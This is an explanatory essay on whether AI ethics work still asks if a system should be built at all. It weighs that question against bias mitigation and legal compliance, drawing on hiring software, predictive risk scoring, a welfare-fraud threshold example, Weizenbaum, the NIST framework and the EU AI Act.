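# Does AI ethics still ask "should we build this?" Technical mitigation, compliance and ethical reflection in product design

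## AI ethics work and the two questions it asks

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies which uses of artificial intelligence are acceptable, who may suffer from them, and what the people who make and buy AI systems should do about it. It began as an academic subject, but companies and governments now also employ people to practise it, usually under the name "responsible AI". These people can ask two questions about a product: whether it should exist, and how to make it less harmful.

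### One hiring tool, two questions

Suppose a firm receives four thousand job applications a year, and a supplier offers software that scores each one from 0 to 100. The supplier would train the software on the firm's records of past applicants and how well they did once hired. Recruiters would then interview only the top scorers.

The *how question* is how to make a system less harmful, assuming the firm will build or buy it. Does software that scores job applicants give women lower scores than men with the same experience? Can a rejected applicant find out the reason? Should a recruiter read a sample of the low-scoring applications? The *whether question* is whether a system should be built, deployed or kept in use at all. Should resemblance to past employees decide who gets an interview? Do applicants have a claim to a human reader? Would a clearer job advertisement solve the problem more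 cheaply? These last three questions would remain open even if the software scored men and women exactly alike.

The same work can serve either question. Testing the software for bias helps answer the whether question if the firm does it before signing the contract and is prepared not to sign. If the firm has already signed and can only change the settings in response to the test, it is asking the how question.

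*Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a publicly funded guide for German companies, starts from the how question. It says that for organisations of all sizes, the question is "no longer whether AI will be used, but how". For example, it advises firms that use software to pre-select job applicants to understand why the software prefers certain candidates, so that they can avoid discrimination and justify their choices to applicants and works councils. This is sensible advice, but it only covers how to use the software. The quoted statement is about AI in general, though, and a firm that has decided to use AI somewhere can still refuse to use it for hiring.

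*Mitigation* is a change to a system or its use that reduces a harm without giving the system up, such as retraining the scoring software on better data or adding a human reviewer. It does not always work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, describes practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Deleting it does little if other entries, such as career breaks, carry much the same information. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation, and someone has to accept or refuse it.

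*Compliance* is showing that a system meets requirements that a law, a standard or a company policy set in advance. It mostly addresses the how question, but a law can also forbid a use outright, and then complying means not building. Even then, the legislature has already weighed whether to allow the use, and the firm only checks whether the ban covers its product.

*Deliberation* is weighing reasons for and against a course of action when refusing it is a real option, so a meeting about the fairness of the hiring software is not deliberation if the purchase will go ahead whatever the participants conclude. *Non-development* is deciding not to build a proposed system, and *abandonment* is stopping the development or use of an existing one. Critics use *ethics washing* to describe the use of ethical language or structures to look responsible without changing what one does, such as holding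 a meeting about fairness mainly for publicity.

### Who does the work, and at what stage

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into nine stages. The table merges some of the paper's stages and adds withdrawal.

| Stage | What happens | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Managers ask what problem the system would solve and whether it would beat current practice | Are recruiters missing good applicants, and would a score help? |
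| Problem definition | Designers turn the business need into a technical task | "Good applicant" becomes "resembles people who stayed two years" |
| Data | Engineers collect, label and clean examples | Ten years of applications and personnel records |
| Training | Developers fit a statistical model to the data | The model picks up which features went with staying |
| Testing | Testers check that the system works and is good enough to release | Comparing scores for men and women |
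| Launch | The system becomes part of a larger decision process | Recruiters begin to see scores |
| Monitoring | Staff track how the system behaves and respond to problems | Complaints from applicants, scores that drift over time |
| Withdrawal | The organisation takes the system out of use | Recruiters go back to reading applications |

The question of whether to build a system arises most obviously at the proposal stage, which Kuehnert and colleagues define partly as finding out whether AI would bring a net benefit over the status quo. Their test is narrower, since a hiring score could be a net benefit to the firm and still be something the firm ought not to build. The question can also come up again at launch or when monitoring finds a problem.

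Deng and colleagues found that who does ethics work changed markedly over the years they cover. In studies from around 2019 to 2022, the work typically depended on individual advocates. Developers found biases by chance or raised them in informal conversation, and some had instructions to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs: engineers who test for fairness, designers and user researchers, ethics specialists, and policy analysts. Some companies have added steering committees or oversight boards. Outside experts, including clinicians, lawyers and people from civil society, also take part. End users mostly become involved after the core features are final, which leaves little to ask them except the how question.

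This picture comes largely from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work. Most participants were in the United States and Europe.

These people also differ in their skills. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates ethicists who judge a system's goals and outputs against outside norms, such as human rights, from those who try to build ethical commitments into the data and the model. The first job requires little technical knowledge, while the second falls mostly to computer scientists. The third kind of AI ethics studies how a system and the practices around it shape each other, for instance how a score changes recruiters' habits. The whether question seems to fit best with judging goals and the how question with building fixes, though the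 fit is loose. Ratti also notes that ethicists inside companies have to persuade colleagues to accept constraints that may cost the company money. Outside critics don't face that pressure, but they usually have no say in product decisions.

### Weizenbaum's argument

The question of whether to build something is older than any of these jobs. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and used them to form questions in reply. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some colleagues saw the beginnings of cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum drew the opposite lesson, which he set out in *Computer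 Power and Human Reason* (1976).

The argument applies however intelligent computers become. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that his book sets no upper bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. The book starts from the premise that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, including the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in these areas, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that computers ought not to be given such tasks, and that the limits on their use are "statable only in terms of oughts".

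This rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which SSRC's Just Tech summarises in its entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is computation that a programmer can in principle specify, while choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotion and other non-mathematical factors. If Weizenbaum was right, proof that the hiring scores predict performance very well would not settle whether the firm should use them.

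McCarthy asked what could be wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. This is a fair reply, but it depends largely on an empirical prediction about patients' self-image, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief, without evidence.

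In a 1976 review that akito-fujita reposted in 2023, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan objected to the book on the grounds that competent managers and physicians will learn the limits of their tools before using them. He responds to the question of whether to build a tool by describing how people should use it, so he takes the tool for granted and asks for better users.

Weizenbaum's distinction between "can a computer do this?" and "should it?" holds up much better than his test for which applications to refuse. He proposed refusing those that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and those with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping. Stephen Downes finds this part of the case weak and points out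 that Weizenbaum did not claim his judgments were morally binding on anyone but himself. Speech recognition is now an ordinary feature of telephones and helps people who cannot type. The worry about surveillance was reasonable, but a test that rules out unforeseeable side effects would rule out almost any widely useful technology.

### Principles, tools and laws

When AI ethics became a wide public concern in the 2010s, the first large response was to write principles. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 70 such documents in three years, from companies such as Google and IBM as well as governments and academic groups. The documents largely converged on the principles that AI should do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, be just, and be explainable. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced that its 36 members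 and six other states had adopted a set of principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a similar set three days later.

Principles gave developers little to work with, and Morley and colleagues urged the field to move from the "what" of ethics to the "how". By "how" they meant how to put a principle into practice, which is broader than the how question defined above. One requirement on their list was about whether to build a system: it needs a clear purpose and a clear benefit, and nobody should build one "for the sake of it". But their motive leaned toward building, because they worried that scandals and distrust would slow the adoption of AI and deprive society of its benefits.

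Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources and sorted the available tools into a grid of five ethical principles by seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The tools were spread unevenly, and the largest group was for explaining a model's outputs at the testing stage, probably in part because explanation looked like a problem that mathematics could solve. Most tools were hard to use. Morley and colleagues meant the tools to aid discussion and warned against treating ethics as a box-ticking exercise, but they also expected developers to use them as evidence of compliance once governments set standards.

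Six years later Kuehnert and colleagues examined 226 tools. Of the 82 that had any evidence of validation, 59.8 per cent addressed model training and 17.1 per cent addressed the proposal stage. Only one of the validated tools, Microsoft's Community Jury, involved affected communities in the proposal stage. This is suggestive, but a count of published tools is weak evidence about decisions, because a board can turn down a product without a toolkit. The review also left out purely conceptual papers and high-level guidance, which probably contain much of the discussion about whether to build.

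It is not clear that either principles or tools changed much. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) cite several studies in which guidelines had little effect on what developers did, and propose tools fitted to particular industries as the next step. They tried their own by writing to 40 makers of self-driving cars. The nine responses indicated that ethics comes up more often in the later phases of a project. This is weak evidence, although it fits the uneven spread of the tools.

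In the 2020s, laws and official standards joined the voluntary documents. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Deng and colleagues report that companies have been turning voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and that some practitioners fear documentation will stop prompting reflection and become a compliance exercise. But the same review also reports that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of ethical issues than others, and often traced that awareness to EU regulation.

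### The dispute

Critics argue that AI ethics work has shifted from asking whether to build a product to asking how to build it, and that something valuable has been lost as a result. They attribute the shift to mitigation and compliance work (the *crowding-out claim*). Others reply that an organisation can do this work and still seriously ask whether to build the product (the *coexistence claim*), and that mitigation sometimes provides the evidence for stopping.

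Each of the critics' three claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one. The work could have shifted for reasons unrelated to compliance. Companies may have hired ethics staff only after committing to AI, in which case the checklists are a result of the shift rather than its cause. The shift might also do little harm if legislatures or senior managers now decide whether to build a product before the ethics staff see it.

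The shift is hard to measure. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) points out that much research concerns systems that already exist, while little concerns the conditions under which people decide against developing one. If a firm rejects a proposed hiring tool at the first meeting, for example, researchers will rarely learn of it.

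## What "should we build this?" asks

The whether question breaks down into at least five smaller ones, which the hiring software from the last section can illustrate:

- Is the purpose acceptable? A firm may look for capable staff, but it may not use the software to screen out trade unionists.
- Can the system do what its makers claim? Perhaps nothing in an application reveals who will do well in the job.
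- Is using it legitimate even if it works, or do applicants have a claim to a human reader?
- Is there a better alternative, such as a clearer job advertisement or doing nothing?
- Who is entitled to decide? The managers, the software supplier, the works council and the legislature might all claim a say.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a good answer to the easiest one doesn't settle the rest.

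### An unacceptable purpose

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire, in the form of a research article, about a system whose main fault is its purpose. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into a nutritious slurry and sells it as food. When volunteers run short, the company builds an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then uses their photographs to pick out those who look over 60. Drones collect the people it selects.

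Keyes and colleagues play the consultants who make this system ethical. They audit it for fairness, accountability and transparency, standards that AI researchers and technology companies widely endorse. In their invented test on 900 photographs, the algorithm selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 1.1 per cent of white non-binary people. The company's engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. Afterwards, the selection rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender lie between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent.

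The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6 per cent, and the rate for every other group goes up. If each group counts equally, the average rises from about 9 per cent to about 50. The company has made the system fairer by selecting far more people to kill. Selecting nobody would also have made the rates equal, but a comparison between groups gives no reason to prefer that option.

The other two repairs are similar. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a human operator reviews the objection. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards, and if there was a mistake, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount as compensation. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards the person received.

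A better appeal would not help much, although a defender of auditing could fairly reply that ten seconds is no appeal at all. The appeal covers only errors in classification. Even with a year and a good lawyer, an old man could argue only that he has more friends than the company's data show, not that the company should not kill friendless people. Keyes and colleagues attribute this second objection to imagined critics, who complain that the audit "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

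The satire needs only one counterexample to show that a system can meet these three standards, at least as an auditor might measure them, and still be monstrous. It isn't evidence that audits are useless or that a real ethics team would have approved the drones.

### Systems that cannot work

Logan-Nolan's algorithm at least works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many real systems do not, and that critics of AI overlook this almost as often as its sellers do, a habit they call the functionality assumption. Fairness researchers, for example, often look for the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the system has some accuracy to begin with. Auditors of hiring tools mostly compare how often different groups pass, and rarely check whether the scores predict anything about the job.

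Raji and colleagues sorted 283 cases from a public database of AI incidents, dated 2012 to 2021, by how the systems failed. They used four categories: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. In one engineering failure, Idaho had to throw out two-thirds of its past records because of errors, but still used the rest to build a formula to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities. Because they picked cases in which the technology had failed, we cannot use their collection to estimate how often AI fails in general.

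Raji and colleagues argue that if a product works, people have to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, but if it doesn't, there is little to weigh and it should not be on the market. This argument is attractive because people who disagree about justice can still agree on a test of performance. However, most of the failures in the collection are not reasons to decide against building a product. Idaho could have collected better data, and when engineers can repair a fault, the question is again how to build the product. Only the impossible tasks give a reason never to start, and *To Build or Not to Build?* points out that Raji and colleagues do not specifically discuss non-development.

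Some tasks are impossible because nothing connects the data to what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". The announcement comes close to a real Mulching Proposal, since it presented fairness as a merit of a system that had no valid task. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the data do not exist. Software that predicts crime would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but the police only have records of the crimes that people report or officers notice.

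*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) calls systems of both kinds "Impossible AI" and discusses software said to detect emotions or sexual orientation. The case against emotion recognition is that it relies on a uniform link between inner feelings and outward expressions, which psychologists have repeatedly failed to find. This argument has influenced the EU's AI Act. The first draft only required companies to tell people about emotion recognition and to protect their data. Campaigners objected that such rules would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, and the final Act bans it in workplaces and schools, though with exemptions for investigating crime.

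Not everyone accepts that these tasks are impossible. Some researchers think better data would make emotion recognition work, and Sharma adopts the label provisionally, without defending it for each system. It also matters whether the task itself is impossible or only beyond current technology. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of an AI too intelligent for people to control "extremely premature", a judgement that progress since then has made look dated. An objection based on the weakness of today's models may likewise no longer apply in a few years, but better models will not help if there is nothing in a face to measure.

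Hiring software may have the same problem. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that, as far as he knows, suppliers have never let outsiders audit whether their tools predict job performance, although audits for bias are standard. When testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the same candidate a much higher score.

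### Working systems that may be illegitimate

Narayanan also proposes a thought experiment about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use the program if ProPublica had found no such gap. Courts would still be locking people up before trial for what they might do later, and legal philosophers have long argued over whether this fails to respect people as responsible agents. Narayanan does not take a side, but he is right that equal error rates would not settle the debate.

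*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions is doing this, and so is the firm that scores job applicants. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not, nor is one that trains software to imitate its admissions officers, because that software copies past judgments rather than predicting the applicant's future.

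Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that they expect in any such system.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who is about to move to another city gains little from help meant to prevent dropping out |
| The system predicts a stand-in for what matters | Software that picks patients for extra care predicts their medical costs instead of their medical needs |
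| The training data come from different people | A lender has repayment records only for people who received loans |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Technical fixes cannot remove disparities between groups | A risk score can be equally reliable for two groups and still produce more false alarms in one |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | Reviewing a contested decision takes staff who understand both the data and the model |
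| People adapt to the score | A proposed formula for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after their own |

The disparity between groups follows from arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 8 of them wrongly. Someone who will not reoffend has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged in the first group (20 of 50) and a 10 per cent chance in the second (8 of 80). Equalizing these chances would make one of the other two rates unequal.

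Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws come from steps that every such system shares, and that developers cannot remove them without losing the speed and low cost that made the system appealing. So these systems generally fail to be as accurate, fair and efficient as their sellers claim. The public accepted the systems because of those claims, and in the paper's view living up to them is a minimum condition for using this kind of power legitimately. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system of this type should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They complain that campaigners currently have to prove harm one system at a time, and offer 27 questions that a developer should have to answer first.

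They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and examined eight. They report some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. But they chose the eight partly because the decisions were serious and the documentation was good, so these systems may not be typical. In 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. This evidence is enough to justify asking developers for proof, but it is weaker support for a presumption against a whole category, including systems that nobody has examined.

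Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when the stakes are high, when people cannot go elsewhere, when a government is deciding, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. They would demand less from a travel agency that sends advertisements to people it predicts may want a holiday, because a wrong prediction does little harm. The hiring firm would need less justification than a court because its applicants can try other employers, though that matters less if the other employers use the same software.

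### Better alternatives

A system can also predict well, for a good purpose, and still not be worth having. Since 2012, Wisconsin has scored pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 on their risk of not finishing high school, so that schools can help them early. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the scheme using nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The scores sorted pupils well, with nearly 97 per cent of those marked low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70 per cent of those marked high-risk. This is some evidence against the claim that social outcomes are hard to predict, although most of the pupils marked high-risk graduated too.

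It is much less clear that the scores helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the high-risk cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Being labelled high-risk may have raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

Perdomo and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the state had directed help using only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. This simpler method would have done at least as well. It is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it requires no file on each child. Five schools account for a tenth of all the dropouts in the state, so finding the pupils who need help was never the main difficulty. The result comes from past records, not a trial, and it assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is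 not already very likely to graduate. They also warn against applying it to states with a different social geography.

Wang and colleagues suggest other replacements for prediction, including a return to simple written rules and the use of partial lotteries. The hiring firm could reject applicants who lack the required qualifications and choose whom to interview at random from the rest. If nobody can predict who will do well, a firm that uses a lottery is at least being honest about that. Removing bias from hiring software is "a bandage for a bandage" if, as Narayanan suspects, firms buy the software partly to avoid admitting that their hiring methods don't work.

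The software can also be the better option. Doing nothing usually means leaving the decision to recruiters or judges, and Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. A presumption against new systems leaves the old practice without the same scrutiny, even though it could be worse.

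### The right to decide

A person can be good at making a decision without having the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who is bad with money. Even if you would invest the friend's savings more wisely and with the best intentions, you aren't entitled to take them over. They criticise Wang and colleagues for discussing legitimacy in terms of accuracy, efficiency and fairness, because these describe how well someone uses a power but don't explain why that person should have it.

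The criticism is fair, although Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat these qualities as necessary but not sufficient. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues wrote that the concerns they raise cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". That describes their argument better than "illegitimate" does, because they mainly show that the systems don't deliver what their sellers promise.

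Stone and Mittelstadt think the question of who holds power should come first, because a debate about whether power is used fairly assumes that the user is entitled to it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, puts the questions in the same order. It gives the example of software that analyses faces, where equal accuracy for all races would not address people's fear that governments will use the software to oppress them.

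Stone and Mittelstadt do not think that every automated decision needs new permission. The law already allows a firm to choose its employees. But if the software's supplier defines a good applicant as one who resembles employees who stayed two years, it has taken over part of that choice without being given the right to do so.

They consider three ways such a right might arise. The people affected could consent, but many do not know the software exists, and someone who badly needs the job cannot easily refuse. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so consent works best when the stakes are lowest. The decision-maker could instead offer reasons that no reasonable person would reject, a test from the philosopher John Rawls. But reasonable people disagree about details such as how many false alarms are acceptable.

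Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which would give everyone equal influence over the decision, though they admit that this does not guarantee good results. A town could vote by a large majority to let Logan-Nolan's drones in, but the vote would not make the drones' purpose any better.

### Is the mulching example too extreme?

It is reasonable to doubt whether the satire can guide anyone, because people need no theory to reject a machine that kills the elderly for food. Real proposals usually offer some benefit, and disagreements about them rarely involve anyone defending murder.

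The best reply is that extreme examples are useful for testing a rule. If a set of standards allows this system, meeting those standards cannot be enough to justify any system, including ordinary ones. The Harrisburg software shows that real researchers can promote a system as unbiased when they should not have been building it. But this reply only shows that we should ask about a system's purpose. It does not tell the hiring firm where to draw the line, and it can make a useful repair to a decent product look like complicity. For ordinary cases, the factors Wang and colleagues list, such as the stakes and whether people can go elsewhere, are more helpful than the satire.

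### Systems with no single purpose

A large language model can draft letters, write software and score job applications, so it is hard to say which purpose we should judge. One answer is to judge each use separately. A firm that asks a chatbot to score job applications faces the same five questions as a firm that buys specialised software for the task. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) takes a similar approach to whether such systems work, applying the categories of failure from Raji and colleagues to products built on general-purpose models.

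This works well for buyers but less well for developers. When the company that trains a model decides whether to release it, most of its uses do not exist yet, and the interim report warns that some failures appear only in realistic settings, so earlier tests may miss them. Because the company cannot approve or refuse uses one by one, it has to judge them together, as people do when they argue for halting the development of more powerful models.

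Some objections also concern the supplier more than any particular use. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a British trial in which a chatbot built on OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions about government services. They worry that it gives a private company control over how the public deals with the state, a concern that would remain even if every answer were correct.

### "If we refuse, someone else will build it"

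This argument depends on the assumptions that a rival would build the same thing and that there is no reason to refuse if refusing would not change the outcome.

The first, the prediction that others will go ahead anyway, is often doubtful. It hardly applies to the hiring firm, because what other employers buy does not change how this firm treats its own applicants. It is a more serious argument for developers, but one refusal can lead to others. Oregon dropped a tool for screening families for child neglect after critics reported racial bias in a similar one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to Wang and colleagues, though the Allegheny tool was still in use when they wrote. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If every capable company expects the others to build a system and so builds it too, even companies that would have preferred nobody to build it will do so. A law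 can prevent this by binding them all, as the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does, but only within its own territory.

The second assumption would justify too much. If a rival's willingness to build something were a good enough reason to build it, Logan-Nolan could defend its drones by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. People are responsible for what they do, even when someone else is ready to do the same. The imagined critics in *A Mulching Proposal* accuse the consultants of a similar mistake, "accepting these inhumane infrastructures as inevitable".

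This reply is weaker when the purpose is acceptable and the danger comes from careless work. If a cautious developer withdraws, a reckless one may take over the job, and the first developer's refusal will not help the people who get hurt. The argument is then a comparison of alternatives and needs the same evidence as any other comparison, so the developer should be able to name the likely rival and explain why its own version would do less harm.

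## What mitigation and compliance decide

Once an organisation has a system it wants to keep, it mostly asks the how question. A mitigation team measures a harm, sets a target for reducing it, and then changes the data, the model, the threshold at which the system acts, or the way staff use the results. Finally, someone accepts the risk that remains. An invented example shows how many of these steps involve an ethical choice.

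### Scoring welfare applicants

A welfare office has 10,000 applicants for a benefit, some of whom claim money they are not entitled to. A tool scores each application and flags those above a threshold. An investigator then checks each flagged application while the applicant waits for the money. Amsterdam developed a real model for a similar task.

Group A has 6,000 applicants and group B has 4,000, of whom 300 and 400 respectively have made wrongful claims. The tool flags 60 per cent of the wrongful claims in both groups, but it also flags 10 per cent of the correct claims in group A and 20 per cent of those in group B. An applicant with a correct claim is therefore twice as likely to face an investigation in group B as in group A.

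To fix this, the team raises the score at which the tool flags an application from group B. The share of correct claims flagged in that group falls to 10 per cent, but the share of wrongful claims found also falls, to 45 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims flagged in group A | 570 of 5,700 (10%) | 570 of 5,700 (10%) |
| Correct claims flagged in group B | 720 of 3,600 (20%) | 360 of 3,600 (10%) |
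| Wrongful claims found in group A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Wrongful claims found in group B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Correct claims flagged in total | 1,290 | 930 |
| Wrongful claims found in total | 420 | 360 |
| Share of group A's flags that are right | 24% | 24% |
| Share of group B's flags that are right | 25% | 33% |

The change spares 360 people a needless investigation and lets 60 more wrongful claims through. Calling this an improvement, as many people would, depends on several choices that cannot be settled by arithmetic.

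### The choices behind the numbers

The team first had to decide what counts as a wrongful claim. A parent who misreads the form and a person who invents a child both receive too much money, but few people would want the office to treat them alike. To learn how many wrongful claims the tool misses, the office also has to investigate a random sample of applicants whom nobody suspects. It must also know who belongs to group B, which may mean collecting sensitive data such as ethnicity. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to make this easier. Organisations that use high-risk systems, not only the suppliers, may now process such data in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards to find and correct bias, although the new rule does not require them to look for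 it.

The team also had to choose which kind of equality to aim for. It chose equal rates of false alarms, but the original tool already treated the groups equally in two other ways. It caught the same share of each group's wrongful claims, and almost the same share of the claims it flagged in each group, about a quarter, were wrongful. The repair removed both equalities, which is the same kind of conflict as with the defendants in the last section.

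Equal false alarm rates are a sensible aim because the people they protect have done nothing wrong. Still, someone could object that every wrongful claimant should run the same risk of being caught. The aim can also be met by raising the lower rate. The team could have loosened the threshold for group A until the tool flagged 20 per cent of correct claims there too, which would have made the groups equal with 1,860 people wrongly flagged. Logan-Nolan made its drones fair in roughly this way.

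The stricter threshold spares six people an investigation for each extra wrongful claim that gets through. Whether this is a good trade depends on what an investigation does to someone waiting for rent money and how much worse it is to wrong a person than to lose public funds.

With separate thresholds, two applicants with the same score can get different treatment because of their group, which may itself be unlawful discrimination if the groups are ethnic. The team could instead collect better data or remove a misleading input. The office could also keep paying applicants while it checks them. This would not change the numbers in the table, but it might prevent more hardship than the new threshold does.

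After the repair, 930 people with correct claims still face an investigation, and the manager who accepts this residual risk is unlikely to be one of them.

These figures are relevant to whether the office should score applicants at all, but they can't settle it. With the new threshold, the tool flags 1,290 applications and finds 360 wrongful claims. Checking 1,290 applications at random would find about 90. If the tool had done no better, there would be little point in using it. But even if the tool works, it is still an open question whether a public office may treat people as suspects because they resemble others who broke the rules, and whether a simpler form would prevent most of the errors. The office might also do more good by looking for people who are owed money and have not claimed it.

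### NIST's go/no-go decision

An office that follows NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the best-known American framework, should come across these questions. The framework is voluntary and groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's purpose and likely effects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

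The framework provides for a decision not to build. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under "manage", it has to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST also asks organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI and to have a way of switching off a system that does not perform as intended. It makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose.

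It is less clear how much the provision constrains an organisation. The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. Where no law or sector guideline sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. The welfare office could decide that 930 needless investigations are tolerable, write this down, and go ahead in line with the framework. It could also leave out the go/no-go decision, because organisations may choose which parts of the framework to apply.

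NIST acknowledges that analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that resolving it depends on the values at stake, and the organisation has to justify its choice. When risks are unacceptable, organisations following NIST's framework should stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed". That wording suggests a pause for more mitigation, not a permanent refusal.

Only one of the framework's 72 detailed outcomes is directly about whether to proceed. This is weak evidence of neglect, since one decision to stop can matter more than the other 71 outcomes together. The definition of risk may be a bigger obstacle. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the seriousness of its consequences. A needless investigation fits this definition well, because it happens to 10 per cent of applicants with correct claims. Scoring fits less well, because it happens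 to all 10,000 applicants, and a person who objects to being scored is objecting to the scoring itself rather than to something that might go wrong. An organisation could list the loss of privacy or dignity as a harm, and NIST does mention threats to civil liberties and rights, but such a loss would be hard to put on the same scale as an error rate.

These provisions may change. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an online excerpt from the framework, now carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

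### Uses that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI for certain practices, so organisations cannot decide these cases for themselves. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the banned practices, which include manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, social scoring, and predictions based solely on profiling that a person will commit a crime. Reducing a system's error rate does not make a banned practice lawful. But the ban starts with sale or use, so it does not stop anyone from building such a system in a laboratory.

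It can still be hard to tell whether a product is on the list, and the welfare tool is a borderline case. According to Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI*, the European Commission's guidelines give a similar example of banned social scoring, in which a welfare agency uses various unrelated data to estimate the likelihood of fraud among people who receive household allowances. A tool that compares declared income with tax records is probably lawful, while one that also draws on an applicant's shopping habits may not be. The choice of data can therefore decide whether the office may use the tool, even though it seems to belong to the how question.

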